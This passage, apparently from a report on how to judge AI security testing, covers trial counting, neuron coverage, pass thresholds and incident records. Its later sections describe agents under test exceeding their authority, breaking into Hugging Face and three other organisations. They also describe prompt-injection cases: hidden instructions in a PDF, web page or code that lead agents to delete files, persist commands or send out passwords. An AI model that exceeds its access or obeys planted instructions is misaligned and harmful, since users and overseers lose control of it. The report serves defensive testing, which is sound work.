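Trials are counted differently in adaptive tests. Kaur argues that if an expert tries 100 tickets and bases each on the response to the last, that is one trial, not 100. An independent repeat needs a new start, with a different person or at least no shared information. If five teams each fail to get the password, that counts as five trials, and by the exact formula a sixth team of the same kind could still have up to a 45 per cent chance of getting it.

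A few campaigns can still be strong evidence if the testers are good at telling a weak system from a strong one. Suppose a team breaks 90 per cent of systems with an unacceptable weakness, but finds something that counts as a failure in only 10 per cent of acceptable ones. The likelihood ratio for a single campaign that finds no failure is then 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Kaur calculates that a passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a rate of 0.1 per cent. The 90 and 10 per cent figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a typical testing team.

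A company can estimate the first figure with a *positive control*, a system that the testers should be able to break. For the support assistant, this could be a copy with its filters removed or an older version with a known fault. If the team can't get the password from the control, its failure to get it from the real assistant means very little. The second figure is harder to estimate because someone has to supply a system known to be acceptable.

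### Neuron coverage

Some testers try to show that they have tested enough by measuring how much of the model their tests used. In ordinary software, *code coverage* is the share of a program's code that runs during testing. This measure doesn't work well for a neural network, because almost any input runs the same code. *Neuron coverage* is instead the share of neurons, the network's small calculating units, whose output exceeds some threshold for at least one test input.

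ISO/IEC (2020) lists neuron coverage and five related measures in TR 29119-11, the free Technical Report on testing AI. A supplier could cite the report and claim "98 per cent neuron coverage", which sounds thorough. To judge the claim, a buyer needs to know the activation threshold and whether high coverage helps find faults.

#### The threshold

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network with six neurons. At a threshold of zero, a test covers four of the neurons, so coverage is 67 per cent. At a threshold of 0.75, the same test covers only one, and coverage is 17 per cent.

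Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017) and called it a good measure of how comprehensive a test is. In their experiments, all 10,000 test images in a standard collection of handwritten digits covered only 58 to 84 per cent of the neurons, depending on the network. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered almost all neurons, and reports faulty behaviour even after coverage had reached 100 per cent. Different thresholds for counting a neuron as covered probably explain much of the gap. At a low threshold, 50 support tickets containing no attacks might give nearly full coverage.

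#### Whether it finds faults

Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, which recognised digits, classified small pictures or steered a car. They checked whether sets with higher coverage contained more images that fooled the network. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive relationship, and 33 showed a negative one. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The researchers warn against generating tests in order to raise coverage, but they don't claim that the measure is useless. They also note that they found a lack of correlation and didn't study causes.

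This may seem to conflict with earlier papers in which high-coverage testing found thousands of faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) points out that the tools in those papers also searched for inputs that would fool the network, and that this search probably found the faults. If so, a tester could drop the coverage target and still find nearly as many faults.

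Later work hasn't resolved the doubts about neuron coverage. *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (2025) found that some versions usefully indicate how comprehensive a test set is, but that none of these is robust enough. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews a newer criterion meant to improve on the early ones. Harel-Canada and colleagues experimented on image models, so their results are no basis for a coverage target on a language model. A customer who rents a model from a supplier also usually can't see its neurons, which measuring coverage requires.

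#### What the standard and the syllabuses concede

TR 29119-11 has a separate clause, 9.3, on how effective these measures are. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, complains that the report gives each measure only a couple of sentences and doesn't explain how valid the measure is. The institute also points out that defining an active neuron as one with an output above zero works poorly for some kinds of network, because every output in them is above zero.

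The clearest concession is in the *Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI) Syllabus* (2021) from ISTQB, a body that certifies software testers. The syllabus describes much the same measures and says there is "little objective evidence" that they work. It adds that full neuron coverage is very easy to achieve and may be most useful as a warning when a test fails to reach it. It also notes that there is little objective evidence for the common code coverage measures, even though safety standards have required them for decades.

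In April 2026, ISTQB released the second version of its *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026). The syllabus keeps a section on neural network coverage, and ASTQB's *ISTQB AI Testing v2.0 Sample Exam Answers* (2026) still includes a question on it. The new version also adds sections on red teaming and on why AI testing needs a statistical approach. The coverage section shows that testers should know what neuron coverage is, but it doesn't show that they should use it.

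OWASP uses "coverage" in a more practical sense. Before testing an agent, the team states which parts it will test, how deeply, and with how many attacks. The report then lists the threats the team left out, which OWASP treats as findings. A buyer can check this list without access to the model.

### Pass thresholds and severity scores

A test can pass even though an attack worked. Under OWASP's prompt injection procedure, a test fails if the possible harm is too severe to accept, given how likely the attack is. If the assistant follows a hidden instruction but an alarm lets staff stop it in time, the company may accept the risk and record a pass. Before testing, testers also remove attacks whose harm the company would accept. Both steps are reasonable, but a report that says "all tests passed" should list the attacks that succeeded and those the testers removed.

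OWASP, ISO/IEC 42001 and TS 42119-2 set no numerical limit for a pass. The company has to set one, and the report should say how the company chose it. Even the 5 per cent in the rule of three is a convention unrelated to AI.

Kaur derives a threshold from the cost of mistakes. Suppose a company thinks that releasing an unsafe assistant would be 100 times as costly as delaying a safe one, and initially considers the assistant equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It should then require a likelihood ratio of 1/100 or less, which takes 915 clean prompts if the unacceptable rate is 1 per cent and 9,204 if it is 0.1 per cent. If the company thinks an unsafe release would be only ten times as costly, 458 prompts are enough at the 1 per cent rate. The method shows where the threshold came from, but the costs and starting odds are still the company's judgements.

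Severity scores have the same weakness. For faults in agents, OWASP suggests considering how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effects last across sessions, whether they can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo them. These are sensible questions to ask about the support assistant, but OWASP doesn't give weights for the four factors or data on how they relate to actual losses, so two careful teams could rank the same faults differently.

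Turning such judgements into numbers can hide the problem. Suppose a guide scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A very unlikely leak of a customer database (5 × 1) then gets the same priority as a rude reply that happens every day (1 × 5), although OWASP warns testers not to dismiss rare, high-impact outcomes just because they seldom see them. A report that uses scores should also describe the harm in words, such as "an outsider obtains the password to the main database".

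A company can sometimes use its own records to set the highest attack success rate it will accept. Suppose the support team expects 2,000 hostile tickets a year and would tolerate one leaked password in ten years. The limit is then one in 20,000. By the rule of three, the supplier would need 60,000 independent runs without a leak to show that the assistant meets this limit, and the result would apply only to the kinds of ticket tested. Removing the assistant's access to the password store would take less work.

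## Comparing tested attacks with attacks that happen

The support team's figure of 2,000 hostile tickets a year was invented, and few companies could provide a real one. They can't get it from a testing guide either, because guides list attacks that have worked, often in experiments. Real attackers may lack the access those experiments assumed or may prefer an easier method.

### Whether attackers do the mathematics

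Many evasion attacks in the research use *gradients*, which show how a small change to each part of an input would affect the model's answer. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers use simpler tactics, and that security staff have therefore given low priority to defences against gradient attacks.

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" describes a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, which found no incident that stemmed from the kind of evasion attack that researchers test. The researchers also asked a security company for data from its working phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector had been unsure about some 9,000 web pages, which experts had to sort by hand. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers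 found tricks that were decades old.

This is good evidence that old tricks still work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. An attacker who used them well might have got a confident "safe" from the detector, so the page would not have been among the uncertain ones. A guide writer who cites only the paper's title will miss the caveat in the conference slides, where Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

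The researchers' argument about the effort and money that attacks require is stronger. In a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise, and the query counts don't include the time they spent. The researchers also examined 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

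An attacker looking for the easiest method has good reason to try the support assistant, since a ticket with a hidden instruction takes a few minutes to write. The argument against testing gradient attacks therefore doesn't justify dropping tests for indirect prompt injection.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient-based attacks impractical against network intrusion detection systems, because outsiders can neither see the model's gradients nor freely query it. It also says that no real attacker is known to have used gradients to evade such a system, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim and doesn't check it independently.

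*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers the same objection and suggests that an attacker without gradients could make random changes, keep the best one and repeat. If so, gradients mainly save time, and a tester with full access can use them to find in an afternoon what might take a patient attacker a month. The paper assumes attackers would work this way but doesn't report any who did. When a model fails a gradient test, the tester should therefore test it again with only the access an outsider would have.

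Access to the model may also not be enough for an attack to succeed. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to block bulk attempts, including attacks that rely on many queries, and the sender doesn't get an immediate verdict. Someone who tests only the model in the last layer will overestimate an attacker's chances.

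### How much access outsiders have

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares the assumptions in published attacks with what 271 people who work with AI in industry said outsiders could do to their systems.

| Attack | What researchers assumed | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 13 of 16 papers altered 10–30% of the training data | Fewer than 10.7% took that share of their data from public sources (an estimate) |
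| Evasion through queries | 8 of 11 papers needed 100–1,000 queries | 4.8% set a limit in that range |
| Model extraction | 25 of 40 papers needed 100–100,000 queries | 12.2% set a limit in that range |

Most companies allowed outsiders no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. About 29 per cent of respondents allowed at least 100. The mismatch in the table is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit.

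Only 4.1 per cent of respondents said that outsiders could both see the model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box evasion attack requires. Another 34.6 per cent let outsiders submit inputs but not see the model. A guide that puts white-box evasion first starts with the rarer situation, although an attacker who can't see the model can sometimes practise on a substitute.

These percentages measure opportunities for attack, not rates of attack, and they depend on what respondents knew about their own systems. Grosse and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, social media and online groups, and their sample was weighted towards Europe and North America. They left out people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so the survey is a poor guide for companies that build an assistant on a supplier's language model. Those companies need to list for themselves who can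 give it text.

### What practitioners say has happened

In an earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3 per cent) said yes, and the researchers sorted their descriptions.

| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| No usable detail | 9 |
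| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| An attack on the machine learning itself | 5 |
| Another kind of security problem, such as theft of computing power | 4 |

Even the five attacks on machine learning are uncertain. Three were evasion, but two of those involved recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, which the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. In the third, job applicants spammed a recruitment system. One of the two poisoning cases was vague. In the other, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

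This survey is evidence that attacks on companies' AI happen, and it includes perhaps two fairly clear examples. Citing it to say that 17 per cent of companies have suffered such attacks would be badly wrong. It also doesn't give an annual rate, because the question had no time limit and the respondents were volunteers.

The saboteurs were employees of a partner company with legitimate access to the data, so a test plan that simulates only outsiders would miss attacks like theirs. If contractors label old tickets to train the support assistant, the tester should ask who checks the labels.

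Low numbers could also mean that companies don't notice attacks. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that practitioners lacked the tools to protect their machine learning systems or to detect and respond to attacks on them. The interviews predate ChatGPT, and detection may have improved since.

### What the incident records contain

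MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) labels each of its case studies as either an incident or an exercise. In an exercise, the attackers are usually researchers showing that an attack is possible. However, people often describe all the case studies as things that happened to victims. For example, EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, says that ATLAS has "57 real-world case studies".

We counted the labels on 13 consecutive cases, AML.CS0042 to AML.CS0054, in a copy of release 2026.07 dated 5 August 2026. Five were labelled as incidents and eight as exercises. MITRE added all 13 between December 2025 and March 2026, so the proportion may differ in the rest of the collection. The five incidents vary more than one would expect from the label.

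| Case | What the attacker did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SesameOp | Used an OpenAI service to pass commands to malware | The attacker spied on a system for months |
| Skynet | Hid a prompt injection in malware to fool AI malware detectors | Researchers found it ineffective on the models they tried |
| LAMEHUG | Used a language model to write commands for malware on infected computers | Ukrainian authorities reported attacks on the security and defence sector |
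| Amazon Q | Added code to a programming tool that told an AI agent to delete files and cloud resources | Amazon distributed the code, but a syntax error stopped it from running |
| Postmark | Published an imitation of an email company's connector for AI agents | The connector copied users' emails to the attacker |

No outsider manipulated a victim's model in any of the five cases. SesameOp and LAMEHUG used AI services to attack ordinary computers. The Skynet and Amazon Q attackers tried to influence an AI system and failed. The Postmark attacker succeeded without needing to fool a model. The imitation connector worked normally until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, and then an update added the attacker's address to every email as a hidden recipient.

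A technique can have the ATLAS "Realized" label without having caused any harm, so a tester who uses the label to justify a test should read the case behind it.

The Postmark and Amazon Q cases suggest that the company should run the supply chain test in the AI Testing Guide on its support assistant. It should find out who publishes the connector that sends the assistant's replies, whether new versions install themselves, and who can change the code. A tester would not learn these things by filing 1,000 tickets with hidden instructions.

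Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, using a different collection of 32 AI security incidents drawn from published and newly gathered reports. They found that many of the incidents stemmed from a failure to follow established security and privacy practice. This supports doing the penetration test as well as the AI security test, though the incidents are not a random sample, since they come from whatever reports were available.

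#### Why the records don't give rates

An attack's success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Incident records include only some of the successes and usually omit the number of attempts. The rule of three can't be used here because it requires the number of trials, and an attack with no recorded incidents could have been tried ten times or ten million times.

Incomplete counts can make the rarer of two attacks look more common. Suppose a database has 20 reports of stalled AI systems and five of copied models. A stalled system is obvious, so perhaps half of all cases are reported. A rival copying a model through ordinary-looking queries is hard to notice, so perhaps only one case in 50 is reported. The true numbers would then be 40 stalled systems and 250 copied models. These reporting rates are invented, and nobody has good figures for the real ones.

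The databases also collect different things. Some include vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited, while others include only events that caused harm, and their quality checks vary. General databases of cyber incidents often make it hard to find cases that involve AI. Adding the totals would mix these categories and count some events twice.

Grosse and colleagues say that published incident reports omit crucial information about the company and its AI application, which makes it hard to study attackers' motives or learn how to prevent similar incidents.

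Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents*, point out that regulators will require AI safety incidents to be collected, but that nobody had proposed doing the same for security incidents. They suggest a common machine-readable format that links to existing databases. This would make reports easier to compare, but companies would still have to notice attacks and be willing to report them.

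Cases can also take months to appear in ATLAS. MITRE added the Postmark case in March 2026, six months after the event. In January 2026, it added an exercise from October 2024. Cunningham says that ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases and produced its first "rapid response" report on an emerging incident. A guide writer who finds no incident for a new attack should check again before publishing the guide.

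A company can often get better figures from its own system than from any public database. It can count the tickets its filters block, search old tickets for hidden text, and record each time the assistant calls a tool it had no reason to use for that ticket. These counts miss attacks that nobody recognised, but the company knows the total number of tickets they were drawn from.

### Agents

Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that research on agent security was at an early stage. Much of what ATLAS has added since then concerns agents. All eight exercises in our sample involve agents or software for building applications on language models.

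Six of the eight relied on planted instructions. In one, the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a PDF file. When a user asked a version of Claude that can operate a computer to work with the file, Claude ran a command to delete the user's files. Another involved OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's devices. A web page caused it to run a script that planted further instructions for later sessions, and the attacker could then keep sending it commands. A test that stops after one reply would miss this, so testers need to check what the agent has stored and start a new session.

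The other two attacks began with more conventional faults and didn't need a hidden instruction to get in. One researcher found hundreds of control panels for OpenClaw (then called ClawdBot) exposed on the internet, some with no login, and reached stored passwords and keys for other services. Another team showed that clicking a malicious link could give an attacker control of a user's agent, because a script stole the token that proves the user's identity.

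An exercise can still provide evidence about real users. The researcher who examined the control panels also published an add-on for the assistant. A hidden instruction in the add-on made the assistant contact the researcher's server and did nothing else. Within eight hours, 16 users had downloaded and run it. MITRE classes this as an exercise because the researcher meant no harm, but the users hadn't agreed to take part. Their downloads are better evidence that people install add-ons without checking them than a laboratory test would be.

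The safeguards around an agent also affect how serious an attack is. In a demonstration against Cursor, a programming tool, a web page included instructions for the agent to send out files containing passwords, but Cursor asked the user for permission before running the command. A tester should record whether such a prompt appears and whether it clearly shows what the command will do, since a user who approves dozens of commands a day may approve this one too.

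These cases show that attacks on agents are practical, and they give testers many examples to imitate. They are weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed against a given agent, because researchers publish demonstrations that work.

### When the agent under test is the attacker

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published reports on the attack in August. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would be scored. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

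Most threat lists start with an attacker who wants to misuse or damage an AI system. In these incidents, the AI system exceeded its authority without anyone planting an instruction or poisoning its training data. The NIST report and OWASP's AI Exchange leave out unwanted behaviour that no attacker caused, so neither has an obvious place for the developer's side of the incident.

Other lists come closer to covering agents that gain or misuse access. The excessive agency entry in the Top 10 for LLM Applications fits an agent that misuses access it was given, but it fits less well when an agent finds a way to get access nobody meant it to have. The AI Testing Guide has tests for limits on agent behaviour and for goal alignment, and a tester could start from either.

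The usual lists still work for the organisation whose systems the agent enters. That organisation faces an outside attacker, and the steps in ATLAS for gaining access, stealing credentials and taking data apply whether a person or a program carries them out. One company can therefore list the event in its risk register as an ordinary intrusion while another has no entry for it.

A tester can add a simple check for this by giving the support assistant a legitimate task that it can't complete with its permissions, such as answering a question about a file it isn't allowed to open. A safe assistant reports that it can't do the task. If the assistant looks for another way to get to the file, the tester has found a fault without using any hostile input.

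#### Containing the test

Testing with the production tools and permissions, as OWASP advises, makes the results more realistic, but a successful attack can then do real damage. If the support assistant can access the real password store and send email, a successful test may send the real password to a real address.

Simulated environments such as AgentDojo avoid this problem but are somewhat less realistic. A company can also copy its production set-up and change only the parts that could cause harm. For the assistant, the tester would put a fake password in the store, redirect all outgoing messages to a server the tester controls, and block every other connection. Before the first run, the tester should try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment, because the configured block may not work.

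Anyone choosing a guide for testing agents should check whether it covers these points, as well as who can stop a test and what happens if the agent reaches someone else's system. The owner of the tested system can authorise testing only on their own systems, so the test is no longer authorised once the agent reaches someone else's.

### Whether following a guide reduces incidents

Finding a real fault in a test prevents an incident only if an attacker would have exploited it, the company fixes it, the fix still works when the attack is reworded, and the attacker has no equally good alternative. Testing guides mostly cover finding faults, and evidence about the other conditions is much harder to get.

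Sceptics have focused on what companies claim red teaming can do. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined recent cases in the AI industry and surveyed the research. They conclude that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater", meaning measures that look protective but protect no one. They accept that companies may be using it effectively in private, so their criticism is narrower than "security theater" suggests.

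*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) instead argues that current efforts focus too narrowly on technical weaknesses in models and have drifted away from using red teaming to think critically about a whole plan. The five ATLAS incidents fit this criticism. For example, prompting Amazon Q's model would not have found the token with excessive permissions that let the attacker in, but a critical look at how the developers managed code changes might have.

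Practitioners are more positive about red teaming. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) presents eight lessons and several case studies from Microsoft's work on more than 100 of its products. It acknowledges a "healthy dose of skepticism" about how well red teaming works. It also says that red teaming should imitate real attacks on complete systems and go beyond model benchmarks, and the critics largely agree.

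Experience with 100 products is a good basis for advice on how to run a test. But lessons and case studies can't show how many incidents the testing prevented, because that requires a comparison with similar untested products. The lessons also come from the team that did the testing, and a red team is unlikely to publish a paper showing that its work achieved little.

Comparing companies that test with companies that don't could easily mislead. In the 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues found that organisations that had experienced a circumvention tended to have more protective measures, as did those that thought they were likely targets. Companies probably add these measures after an attack or because they expect one, but a simple comparison would make the measures look like a cause of attacks.

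Comparing one company's incidents before and after it adopts a guide is also unreliable, because a team that starts testing for prompt injection usually starts logging tool calls too, and then notices attacks it would once have missed. Recorded incidents could rise even if the actual number fell.

A company with many similar products could measure the benefit of testing by installing the same logging on all of them, then choosing at random which half to test this year and which half next year. After a year it would compare the number of successful attacks by outsiders in the two groups, leaving out the testers' own. It would need many products or many attacks, since a difference between one incident and three could easily be chance. It would also have to repair any serious fault straight away in every product that shares it, which would make the groups more alike and the benefit of testing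 look smaller.
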